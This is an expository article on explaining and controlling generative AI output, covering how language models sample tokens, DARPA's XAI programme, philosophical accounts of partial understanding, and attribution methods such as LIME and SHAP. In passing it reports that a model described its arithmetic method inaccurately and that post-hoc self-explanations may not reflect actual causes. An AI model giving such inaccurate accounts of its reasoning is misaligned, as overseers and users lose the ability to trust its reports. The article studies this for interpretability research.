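# Explaining and controlling the output of generative AI: what users can understand and what partial explanation achieves

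## What the explainability and controllability goals ask

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to let people understand how an AI system arrived at its output. It grew up around systems that sort and predict, such as software that labels photographs or scores loan applications. Generative models are instead trained to produce new text, images or other content in response to a prompt. An explanation of such an output is an account of why the model produced it, and does not show that the output is correct. A companion aim, controllability, concerns how far users can bring the output to the result they want. Both aims depend on having some idea of what happens between the prompt and the output.

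### How a model produces its output

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The language model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer changes the numbers. One part of the layer, called attention, mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". These intermediate lists are the model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes them as the numbers in the middle, between the words that go in and the words that come out.

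At the end of the stack the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which holds tens of thousands of entries or more. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that whoever runs the model can change. Suppose that only three tokens were in contention, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent; at 0.5 the first rises to 87 per cent. The software then draws one token at random in these proportions (some systems discard the unlikeliest candidates beforehand, or simply take the top one). It adds the token to the end of the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 such rounds.

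Training determines the scores, and *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) divides it into as many as three phases. First, the model learns to predict missing or following words in a very large body of text. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with the desired responses, and finally adjust it towards answers that people rate as helpful, honest and harmless. The resulting rules exist only as the values of the model's parameters, of which the largest models have hundreds of billions. The user also may not see the whole input. When a chatbot searches the web, for instance, a separate program fetches the pages and inserts them into the prompt, along with an instruction to answer from them.

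Many image models work by diffusion. In training, developers add noise to pictures in small steps until only noise remains, and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, it starts from random noise and removes a little at a time, while a numerical encoding of the user's text guides each step towards the description.

### Where the goal came from

The best-known statement of what explanation is for comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. According to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit, DARPA formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), sought techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. Because the standard is appropriate trust,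 an explanation fails if it makes people trust a system more when it is wrong.

Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe the intended user as someone who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions. One of their examples is an intelligence analyst who needs to know why software flagged certain activity for further investigation. They list the questions this user would ask: why the system did that and why not something else, when it succeeds and when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. The first two questions are about a particular output, and the rest are about the system's general behaviour. The programme's evaluation framework marked correction as extra credit, and Gunning and Aha write only that explanations would "perhaps" let users correct mistakes.

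The framework also called for research teams to measure the value of explanations through experiments with users. These would assess users' satisfaction, their mental model of the system (whether they could predict what it would do), their task performance and whether their trust in the system was appropriate. In one test condition, the system would give only partial explanations so that researchers could assess what particular features of an explanation contributed.

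DARPA's Matt Turek reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that the user studies had drawn about 12,700 participants by July 2021. People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that didn't. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. This suggests that users' preference for explanations is poor evidence that the explanations help. Turek's slides don't include effect sizes, so we can't estimate from them how large the benefits were.

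A short history of the field, published in 2023 by Mihály Héder of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, describes the aim as intellectual oversight. The builders of early, logic-based AI had such oversight, he writes, because they could see exactly what was happening inside their systems. Anyone who has a neural network's file can likewise read every number in it, but reading the numbers does not produce understanding, so Héder prefers the term "epistemic opacity" to "black box". He defines transparency as whatever in a system allows a person to understand and oversee it, and says it varies with what that person already knows.

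DARPA's formula concerns a user who wants to do a task better, while the other concerns oversight, which someone such as an auditor can exercise without having a task to do. For commercial generative models, lack of access is a further obstacle. Schneider points out that users and outside researchers cannot inspect the internals or training data of the most widely used systems, which rules out many explanation methods whether or not users could understand the explanations.

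### Why generation is harder to explain than classification

DARPA's programme worked on classifying events in multimedia data and on how autonomous systems choose actions. Gunning and Aha give the example of a system that labels a picture as a cat with a probability of 0.93. The explanation they hope for is that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws. Whether or not those features drove the label, the label is clearly what the explanation has to account for.

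According to Schneider, a yes-or-no classifier outputs one bit of information and a classifier with a great many categories outputs a few dozen at most, while a generated text or image contains thousands to millions. For text, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one token can carry up to about 15.6 bits, so a 200-token answer can carry up to roughly 3,100.

Each round of generation is a classification with the vocabulary as the set of labels, so in a sense the older methods still apply, 200 times over. But hardly anyone wants to know why the forty-third token was "usually". People ask why the answer was so cautious, why it left out a treatment they had read about, or why its tone was patronising. These are properties of the whole passage, and no single round determines them. Schneider concludes that it is nearly impossible for a user to understand the reasons behind every detail of an output.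 Any explanation that a person can take in will have to be selective, and in that sense partial.

Sampling complicates explanation further. In the three-token example above, the second candidate has a 24 per cent chance of being drawn. An explanation can account for that probability, but nothing in the model or the prompt explains why the token was drawn on a particular occasion. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so opening an answer with "No" instead of "Usually" may shape everything that follows. The best explanation of the third sentence may therefore be the first sentence, which may itself be partly due to chance.

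Conversation also makes output harder to explain, because the output depends on several rounds of exchange and on how the user responded in each. Researchers can check a classifier against known labels, but a summary or a letter has no single right answer. Schneider argues that this makes both the outputs and explanations of them hard to score.

### What generative models add to the requirements

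Researchers had already agreed in earlier work that an explanation should, among other things, match the model's actual process and be understandable to people. Schneider's survey adds requirements that generative models create or make more pressing.

One goal is verifiability. Language models can be fluent and wrong at once, so an explanation should help users check the output without too much work. If users cannot check the explanation either, they may reject a correct answer because of a bad explanation, or accept a false one because of a good explanation. Another goal is interactivity. The output is too large to explain in full, so users need to be able to ask about the part that matters to them.

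Security, by contrast, is a reason to explain less. Schneider cites a study of price negotiations between people and language models in which the people asked the model for its decision criteria, which a human negotiator might have withheld, and used the answers to get better deals. Cost, the last of these, includes the expense of building explanations and the value that others can extract from them. Academic researchers trained a model named Alpaca on text from one of OpenAI's models instead of collecting data from people, and written-out reasoning is more useful for such training than answers alone. A company therefore has commercial reasons to explain less than its users would like, apart from any technical limits.

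These requirements are reasonable, but Schneider argues for them without testing them, and the survey deliberately omits most of the detail on how to evaluate explanations and how people use them. It dates from April 2024 and is best read as a starting point. Later research has extended it, particularly on model internals, where Anthropic now has a method that turns activations into readable text.

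### Three audiences

The person who uses the output usually has to decide whether to act on an answer, send a letter or publish a picture. She needs a short explanation of that particular output in ordinary words. Héder's example of such an explanation is a music service's note that people who listened to one thing also liked another. The note lets the listener judge how seriously to take the suggestion, without mathematics or any detail about the algorithm's internals.

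Developers want detail that would only burden users. In Turek's scheme, developers use explanations to modify and refine the system, and a single strange answer matters to them mainly as a sign of a wider fault. They will accept a less readable explanation if it is more precise, and they can look inside the model and rerun it. Schneider observes that generative AI blurs the line between developers and users, since people with no programming skill now build and offer applications on top of a commercial model. These people have the responsibilities of a developer but little more access to the model than a user has.

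A person affected by a decision may also need an explanation, even if she has never used the system. A tenant whose landlord used a chatbot to assess her application did not write the prompt, cannot run it again and may not know that a model was involved. She needs to know which facts about her counted and whether she can contest the result. The law gives some people in her position a right to certain explanations. The draft transparency standard that Héder discusses, IEEE P7001, classes people like her as "bystanders", who do not use a system but may still be affected by it. It classes auditors, accident investigators and expert advisers in court cases as experts with their own requirements. An affected person can often get a competent answer only through these experts' work.

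### The companion goal of control

DARPA's phrase "effectively manage" already implied some control over the system, and generative models have made that control central. Users of a classifier accept or reject its label, while users of a generative model expect to shape the result. Schneider puts this need to adjust outputs first among the reasons why explanation now matters more. Early image generators only let users pick a category or change a setting that happened to correspond to something recognisable. Text prompts are far more flexible, but users have to guess which words made the difference.

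The hope is that explanation will improve control, but users can also get what they want without understanding why the system produced it, for example by pressing "regenerate" until a good picture appears. Turek reports an experiment on self-driving cars in which users trusted a system that took their advice, in the form of written rules, significantly more than one that only gave explanations. The finding concerns trust in a driving system and does not show whether the extra trust was deserved.

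Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, studied what people say they want by asking 179 students on online degree courses to rate six aspects of explainability and six of controllability. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for ten of the twelve aspects, though opinions often varied widely. The questions concerned AI-based recommender systems, not generative models.

### An example

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her father, who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, can take ibuprofen for a week for his back pain. The chatbot advises against it, suggests paracetamol instead and recommends talking to the pharmacist. When she asks why, it replies that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, combined with lisinopril, can strain the kidneys.

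The reply is medically sound, but it may or may not be the reason the model gave the advice. The model generated this second reply the same way as the first, sampling one token at a time, with the earlier advice now part of the prompt. The word "lisinopril" in her question may have made the difference, or the model may give a similar warning to anyone who mentions an elderly parent and a painkiller. Its caution may come from medical texts in the training data, from later training in which people rated its answers, or from an instruction that the company put in the prompt and that she cannot see. She wants to know whether to rely on the advice, and perhaps how to get an answer that takes account of her father's kidney tests. Her father, whom the decision affects, has not seen the exchange. The company's engineers want to know whether the model is too cautious in thousands of similar conversations.

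## What counts as understanding an output, wholly or in part

When the woman asked the chatbot why her father should avoid ibuprofen, she may have wanted to know why the advice is right, why the model gave it, or what the chatbot would have said if the details had been different, such as a single tablet instead of a week's course. Knowing any of these can be called understanding the output, but a good answer to one question may not answer the others.

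### Three questions in one word

A pharmacist who knows how the two drugs interact can tell her why the advice is right without seeing the chatbot. This justification would be just as good if the model had produced the advice by accident.

Finding out why the model gave the advice is a job for the company's engineers. If they found a hidden instruction to discourage every painkiller except paracetamol whenever a user mentions an elderly person, they would have a true explanation, but it would give the woman no reason to believe the advice. If anything, it should make her less confident in the next answer, because the chatbot would give the same warning for a healthy man of seventy-five who takes no other medicine.

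She can investigate for herself what the chatbot would have said in other circumstances by changing lisinopril to another drug, or the week to a day, and asking again. Because the software draws tokens at random, she would need to try each version several times. If the warning never changes, she has learned that it doesn't depend on the drug or the duration. She still doesn't know whether the warning is sound, and she can't tell whether it comes from a hidden instruction or from training.

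Researchers also confuse these questions. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, notes that "explanation" in machine learning often means justification, as when people describe how a model operates in order to defend a decision. She also separates understanding how a model works from using it to understand something in the world. Her simplest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. He placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. Even with this low threshold, the board was segregated after several rounds. Anyone can fully understand how the model works, but whether it explains why real cities are segregated depends on evidence about real people, which arrived only years later and was limited.

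A person affected by a decision is owed reasons that both justify it and explain why it was made. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, takes the case of a loan applicant who is told that her income was too low. If the software rejected her for some other reason, the lender has failed her, even if her income would have justified the refusal. The same applies to the tenant whose landlord consulted a chatbot. But for the woman asking about ibuprofen, a sound justification may be enough, wherever it came from.

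### Degrees of understanding

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but according to Fleisher they broadly agree that it comes in degrees and that an "aha" feeling is not the same as understanding. A layperson who learns from a climate scientist that heat and drought make wildfires more frequent has some understanding of wildfires, though less than the scientist. Under Fleisher's working definition, a person understands why something happened if she accepts an explanation of it and can use the explanation's information about causal patterns, which are limited regularities that may have exceptions. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) also defines understanding by what it enables people to do. Defining it this way is practical because researchers can test people's abilities directly, whereas they have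 to rely on self-reports to study feelings.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished several meanings. The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A short decision tree passes this test. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, which would take a person doing one operation a second more than 6,000 years. Later researchers have also used the word in a weaker sense, to mean that a person can use an explanation to predict what a model will do on related inputs. Simulatability is a realistic aim for generative models only in this weaker sense.

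Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For instance, one branch of a medical decision tree might cover all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. The words of a prompt have intuitive meanings, but a single parameter of a language model usually doesn't. Lipton warns that even the weights of a simple linear model can mislead. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity as inputs.

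His third sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. Lipton adds that humans have none of these forms of transparency. People explain their decisions afterwards, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision. He calls this kind of after-the-fact explanation post-hoc interpretability. It includes verbal explanations, pictures of what a network responds to, and comparisons with similar cases, such as "this tumour looks like those tumours". All of these can be useful without revealing how the model works.

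Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency, with scientists and their software in mind. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, with specific hardware and data. Creel argues that each can exist without the others. When cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same function with two standard software packages, they found coding errors that their field hadn't noticed, even though everybody knew which function the packages were meant to compute. Reading the code also can't reveal when cosmic rays have flipped bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope.

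Creel's division of transparency fits chatbots well. The code that runs a language model is fairly short, and engineers know what it does, but they lack functional transparency. Creel says the same of deep neural networks in general, where an observer can trace thousands of neurons through the layers and still not know how much each contributed to the result.

Run transparency is the kind companies could most easily provide and users most often lack. A full log of the ibuprofen exchange would contain any hidden instructions, any web pages the software fetched, the model version, the temperature and the random draws. The log would show whether there was an instruction about elderly people and painkillers, and people could read it without understanding neural networks.

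### What makes an explanation partial

Complete understanding in Lipton's strict sense is not possible for these models, so it helps to specify how an explanation can fall short of it. One example is LIME, a post-hoc method that both Creel and Fleisher discuss. LIME makes many altered copies of one input, for instance by greying out parts of a picture or changing the salary on a loan application. It runs the original model on every copy, then fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the results, counting the copies closest to the original input most heavily. The items with the largest weights become the explanation. In Creel's example, a diagnostic system outputs "flu", and LIME gives the doctor a short list: sneeze, headache, no fatigue.

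This list leaves out most of the factors, since the diagnostic system weighed hundreds or thousands of small ones and LIME reports three or four. It also omits anything that stayed the same in all the copies. If someone applied this kind of method to the woman's question and changed only her words, the hidden instruction would be present every time, so no comparison would show its effect.

An explanation also holds only over some range of inputs. LIME's weighted sum describes the model near one case. Lipton makes a similar point about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influence its label. Changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. Creel warns against judging a whole program by its easiest case, because a program may have one path that anyone can follow, such as one that immediately prints an error message, and be impenetrable otherwise.

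Explanations also differ in their level of detail, and more detail is not always better. Sullivan compares two programs that compute factorials. Given the number 7, one builds up the whole expression 7 × (6 × (5 × …)) before multiplying anything. The other keeps a running product, 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on, until it reaches 5,040. A scientist whose climate model uses factorials doesn't need to know which program it contains, but a programmer who wants to inspect the calculation halfway through has to choose the one that keeps a running product.

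An explanation can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. "The chatbot discourages ibuprofen for anyone on blood pressure tablets" covers a single factor in little detail but applies to many conversations. A diagram of the activations behind one answer is far more detailed but may apply only to that answer. Neither explanation is defective, but either can mislead a user who isn't told its limits and assumes it covers more than it does.

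### The argument for mechanism

A sceptic can accept all these distinctions and still deny that post-hoc explanations provide any understanding, however partial. The argument runs as follows.

1. To understand why a model produced an output is to grasp what the output causally depended on.
2. Nothing constrains a post-hoc explanation to report what the output causally depended on.
3. Therefore a post-hoc explanation gives at most a feeling of understanding, and only a mechanistic account gives the real thing.

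Boris Babic and colleagues put forward a version of this in 2021, which Fleisher quotes. They wrote that post-hoc rationales are not necessarily the actual reasons behind a prediction, or even causally related to them, and called the result "ersatz understanding". Lipton had already described a similar case, in which researchers trained one model to play a game and another to put the game-playing model's strategy into words. They rewarded the second model for matching explanations that human players had given, so its explanations could be plausible whatever the first model was doing. Lipton compares this with colleges attributing admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality", explanations that often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

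Fleisher thinks the strongest version of this argument is more modest. As he reconstructs it, explanation methods compute something different from the original model and match its behaviour imperfectly, so they probably don't provide a *significant* degree of understanding. He accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows.

### Does understanding require the mechanism?

The first premise is hard to deny, but it supports mechanistic accounts only if causal dependence is found inside the model. Fleisher borrows an account of causation from the philosopher James Woodward, on which one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else that bears on the result, changes the second in a variety of circumstances. By this standard, the word "lisinopril" may well be a cause of the warning, and the woman can establish that from outside the model by deleting the word.

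Knowing how a program's output depends on its input can leave out how the program produces that output. Consider again two programs for factorials. One multiplies, and the other looks up the answer in a table that somebody has typed in for the numbers 1 to 20. A tester who tries all twenty numbers finds that the programs agree on every one. The output depends on the input in the same way in both, and for someone who will never need a number above 20, there is nothing more worth knowing. The difference matters at 21, where the table has no entry, and when an answer turns out to be wrong. A wrong entry in the table affects one answer, whereas a fault in the multiplication casts doubt on all of them.

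A chatbot's drug advice raises the same issue. A model may have stored the pairing of ibuprofen and lisinopril as a single item. Or it may represent lisinopril as one of a class of blood pressure drugs and ibuprofen as one of a class of painkillers, and apply a rule about the classes. The two methods would give identical advice on common drugs but different advice on a rare or recently approved one. Trying more cases helps testers tell the methods apart, but they can't try every case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, although most are gibberish. The worry is real, since Anthropic's researchers found that a model added numbers by a method quite unlike the one it described when asked.

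A person can understand an output to some degree without knowing the mechanism, but she mainly lacks grounds for extending her understanding to untested cases. Background knowledge partly makes up for this. Sullivan observes that a sealed box that turns numbers into factorials teaches very little to someone who has never heard of factorials. Someone who already knows what factorials are is missing only how the box computes them. Similarly, a nurse would learn more than a layperson from the same ten answers about painkillers.

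An account of a model's internal mechanisms can be mistaken about causes, just as a post-hoc explanation can, although it can at least be tested on the model's internal workings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the inferences that must hold for a mechanistic claim to be sound. Researchers may be able to read information off a model's activations even though the model doesn't use it to produce the output. If they then alter a component and the behaviour changes, they have shown that the component matters, but not what it does. The paper illustrates the problem with zebra finches. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain song region in the bird's brain, the singing breaks down at once, yet after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers, because the sudden silencing had also disrupted circuits further along. Interventions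 on language models are also hard to interpret, because when researchers switch off some of the units that perform attention, later parts of the network partly compensate, by an amount that varies from one input to another.

### Can post-hoc explanations answer to the facts?

Among post-hoc explanations, the second premise fits self-explanations fairly well, including the chatbot's reply about blood pressure and kidneys, but it doesn't fit LIME. LIME's weighted sum has to match what the original model did on the altered copies, and Fleisher notes that the method shows users when it can't find a decent fit.

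An explanation can be tested afterwards even if nothing constrained it beforehand. If the chatbot warned against ibuprofen because of lisinopril, then removing lisinopril from the question should make the warning weaker or rarer. Researchers have run such tests on self-explanations, with mixed results. If a model warns in 90 of 100 variations of a question, someone who always guesses "it will warn" will be right 90 times without seeing any explanation, so an explanation should be credited only for how much it improves on that guess. If the warning disappears when "lisinopril" is removed, it did depend on that word. But this would happen whether the model had stored the pair of drugs or had represented their effect on the kidneys, so the medical part of the self-explanation remains untested.

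Fleisher's main reply to the sceptic is that a model can provide understanding even when parts of it are false. Scientists routinely use models that misdescribe their subject on purpose, and philosophers call these misdescriptions idealisations. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas, treats the molecules as if they had no effect on one another, which is untrue of every gas. The van der Waals equation corrects for this and is more accurate, yet students who learn the simpler law still understand something about gases. A more extreme example is a model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. It assumes that the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually, and these false assumptions make the relevant pattern visible.

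LIME, in Fleisher's view, idealises in the same way. It simplifies, it indicates that minor factors made no important difference by setting their influence to zero, and it directs attention to the pattern that matters for the question. In one well-known test, a classifier reliably distinguished wolves from huskies, and LIME showed that it was relying on the snow in the background. The linear model was a false description of the network, but it gave the developers the information they needed.

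This shows that an explanation can have value without being literally true, but the argument is weaker for ordinary users. People who work with the gas law know roughly when it fails, but a patient given a list of three symptoms doesn't know when the list fails. Using zeros as a signal also works only if the reader is competent enough to recognise that they are not meant literally. Creel writes that LIME wraps an "ersatz explanation" around the program's true functioning, but also that it gives doctors real access to the logic of a particular decision, which a step-by-step trace of the network would not.

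Idealisation can't answer every complaint about current explanation methods. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that critics accuse them of contradicting one another and being open to manipulation, as well as of being false. She defends idealisation as normal scientific practice but sets out to separate it from deceptive "explanations". The debate needs that distinction, because a lender who adjusts an explanation method until race drops off the list of factors is lying, while a physicist who ignores the attraction between molecules is only simplifying.

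### The link between the model and the world

None of this bears on whether the advice is right. Sullivan argues that a model's opacity matters much less for understanding the world than what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of independent evidence connecting the model to its subject. One of the three about equally opaque neural networks she compares classifies pictures of moles as cancerous or healthy. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates melanoma, so the network can help a doctor explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

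Another network, Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients and predicts 78 medical problems. Here the link is weaker. The network did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes in routine check-ups, so having had the test was a poor sign of illness. This suggests that in other cases the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests and not on the disease. The last network predicted sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. It could tell a gay man from a straight man 91 per cent of the time when given five photographs of each. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network was also using grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, and Sullivan concludes that it explains nothing about where orientation comes from.

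The advice about ibuprofen resembles the mole classifier. Pharmacologists have established the interaction independently, so the woman can come to understand the danger through the chatbot's reply without understanding the chatbot. One may object that the pharmacology then provides all the understanding and the model is dispensable. Sullivan replies that even if models are only temporary tools, knowing more about their insides does not improve our understanding of the subject. In the continuing debate, Jensen (2026) proposes in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* to treat machine-learning models as phenomenological models, the kind that describe a regularity without claiming to show what produces it. In practice, users can gain understanding this way only on topics that other people have already investigated, because the fluent reasons a chatbot gives for a novel claim provide no link.

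### Models that need no explanation, and proof without explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should use models that are interpretable by design, such as short decision trees or scoring rules, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Sullivan quotes her as saying that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". The reasoning is that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be just as accurate, so nobody would need the original. Fleisher reports that Rudin also denies that accuracy always requires opacity, since simple models do about as well in many applications.

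Her argument is strong when the inputs are a few meaningful quantities and the output is a score, but it is hard to apply to writing. Suppose a language model were just a table that gave, for each pair of tokens, the probability of every token that might follow. With 50,000 tokens, the table would need 2.5 billion rows of 50,000 entries each. Every entry would have an obvious meaning, but nobody could understand the table as a whole, and the text it produced would become incoherent within a sentence or two. Lipton argues more generally that a linear model with enough inputs, or a long enough rule list, is no easier to understand than a compact neural network.

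Her advice still applies to parts of a conversation. Whether ibuprofen and lisinopril interact is a closed question, so a company could have its chatbot look the pair up in a checked database and use the language model only to word the answer. The woman could then see the entry behind the advice. The language model, which nobody can read, would still determine things like whether to mention her father's kidney tests and how strongly to word the warning.

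Other writers doubt that explanation deserves the importance it is given. Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that interpretability is an unclear concept and that people want it for the sake of other things, such as justified belief or freedom from discrimination, which they can often secure by other means. If a process is demonstrably reliable, people can be justified in believing its results without knowing how it works. Alex John London, an ethicist, makes a similar argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and lithium helps patients with bipolar disorder although the reason remains uncertain. Medical theories about mechanisms have also often been wrong. London would rather have a system that careful trials have validated for a particular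 use than a less accurate one that comes with an explanation. Lipton had also raised the possibility that, if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy.

This is persuasive about justification, as far as the evidence of reliability extends. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. This was accurate in the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. The model's accuracy on past cases did not reveal this danger, so someone had to examine what the prediction was based on. The philosopher Paul Humphreys suggested improving opaque systems by trial and error. Creel makes a related point in response, that when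 a result can't be checked independently, examining the process may be the only way to catch a mistake.

London's comparison with drugs also shows why general chatbots are hard to test. A drug trial tests a fixed substance at a stated dose for a stated condition, whereas a general chatbot has no defined use and the company may replace the model next month. If testers put 300 medical questions to one version and found no errors, they could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below about 1 per cent, but only for that version and for questions drawn from the same source. Somebody could do this work, and keep repeating it, for a narrow service that answers questions about drug interactions, and the result would probably serve the woman better than any explanation. Nobody knows how to define a trial that covers whatever people may type into a chatbot. Even proof of reliability would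 not answer the engineers' question, because they want to know why the model behaves as it does so that they can change it.

### The feeling of understanding

Psychologists have studied how far the *feeling* of understanding, mentioned in the sceptic's conclusion, can mislead. In a 2002 paper, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described what they named the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of these devices work, and rated their understanding again. Next they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's description, giving further ratings along the way. On average, people lowered their ratings once they had tried to explain the device. The drop was much smaller, or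 absent, when the researchers asked instead about capital cities, the plots of films or procedures such as baking biscuits. People evidently overrated their understanding of how things work more than their knowledge of these other subjects.

Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI explanations in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). They gave people without technical training a spreadsheet-like display that showed how much each input had added to or subtracted from a model's individual predictions. Forty people took part in supervised sessions and 107 online. The participants used these explanations of single cases to form a picture of how the model behaved overall, but they became less confident in that picture when the researchers examined it. Because the study used numerical explanations of a predictive model, it did not test whether the illusion is stronger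 when a chatbot explains something in fluent prose. It seems unlikely, though, that fluent prose would make people more doubtful.

People's own reports that they understand an output are therefore weak evidence that they do, and so are satisfaction surveys and the woman's relief at getting a clear reply. A better check is to ask her what the chatbot would advise if her father took naproxen, a painkiller of the same class as ibuprofen, and then compare her prediction with the chatbot's answer.

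## Explanations that trace an output to the prompt or the training data

A user who deletes "lisinopril" from her question and asks again is testing how that word affected the chatbot's answer. Input attribution automates such tests. It scores each part of the prompt by how much it contributed to the output, and software usually displays the scores as lighter or darker shading over the words. Many of these methods only require sending the model prompts and reading its replies, so outsiders can use them on commercial systems. Other methods look for training documents that may have contributed to the output.

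### Turning text into a number

A program can score the parts of a prompt by measuring how much the output changes when each part is removed. This is easy with a classifier, which already outputs a probability for its label. A chatbot returns a paragraph, so someone first has to choose how to convert it into a number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls such a conversion a scalarizer and compares several.

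If the model's token probabilities are available, the obvious choice is the probability of the original answer. For an altered prompt *x* and an original answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the score is

*S*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The software gives the model the altered prompt followed by the old answer and records the probability the model assigns to each token of that answer, without generating new text. If *S* falls sharply when the software removes "lisinopril", the old answer depended on that word.

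If a service returns only text, the software has to run the model again on every altered prompt and compare each new answer with the original. It can measure how similar the answers are in overall meaning, or use a second model to judge whether one answer implies the other. The choice of measure can affect which words count as important. Suppose that without the words "for a week" the chatbot still warns against ibuprofen but no longer suggests paracetamol. Both measures would be valid, but "for a week" would count as important if the software scored general similarity and as irrelevant if it scored only whether the answer contains the warning.

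Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some pairs of scalarizers ranked the parts of an input in much the same order, but the one based on the model's own probabilities clearly differed from the others. The amount of agreement varied with the task and the model. A heatmap is therefore hard to interpret unless the user knows which number it explains.

The software in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) scores how the words in a prompt affect the likelihood of either an answer the model is likely to give or any text the user supplies. The woman could use it to find out which of her words made "Yes, that's fine" less likely, which is close to asking why the chatbot didn't say that.

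Generating hundreds of new answers is slow and expensive. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) avoids this by taking probabilities from an open model instead of the closed one, but the resulting scores partly reflect how the open model behaves.

### From deletions to scores

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes each part in turn and records how far the score falls. It goes wrong when two parts give similar information. If the prompt mentions both "my elderly father" and "he is 81", deleting either phrase alone may not change the score, so both appear unimportant.

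LIME deletes several parts at once before it fits its weighted sum. It represents each altered copy as a row of ones and zeros, *z*, showing which parts remain, and chooses the weights *w* that minimise

Σᵢ π(*z*ᵢ) (*w* · *z*ᵢ − *S*(*x*ᵢ))² + λ*R*(*w*)

The factor π gives extra weight to copies close to the original. The last term penalizes complicated explanations and can push small weights to zero. LIME normally uses thousands of copies, which would be far too expensive with a large language model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest limiting the number to, for example, ten per part and changing only a few parts at a time. Their software also scores whole sentences first, then splits only the important ones into phrases or words.

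SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among partners. The Shapley value of one part of a prompt is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. A prompt with 20 phrases has more than a million subsets, so practical versions sample the subsets or consider only neighbouring phrases together.

Suppose that someone asks for a letter and adds phrase A, "use her full title", and phrase B, "this is for the official record". A program rates the letter's formality. Compared with a letter requested without either phrase, A alone raises the rating by 0.2, B alone by 0.1 and both together by 0.7. A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after B, while B adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after A. The Shapley values are therefore

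A: ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.4
B: ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.3

These values add up to 0.7, the whole rise. But the phrases' separate effects account for only 0.3 of it. The other 0.4 appears only when the phrases occur together. The formula assigns half of that to each phrase, but the resulting values don't show this. They would have been the same if A alone had raised the rating by 0.4 and B alone by 0.3, with no joint effect. The difference matters to a user who deletes B to make the letter less formal, because the rating would drop to 0.2 in the original case and to 0.4 in the other.

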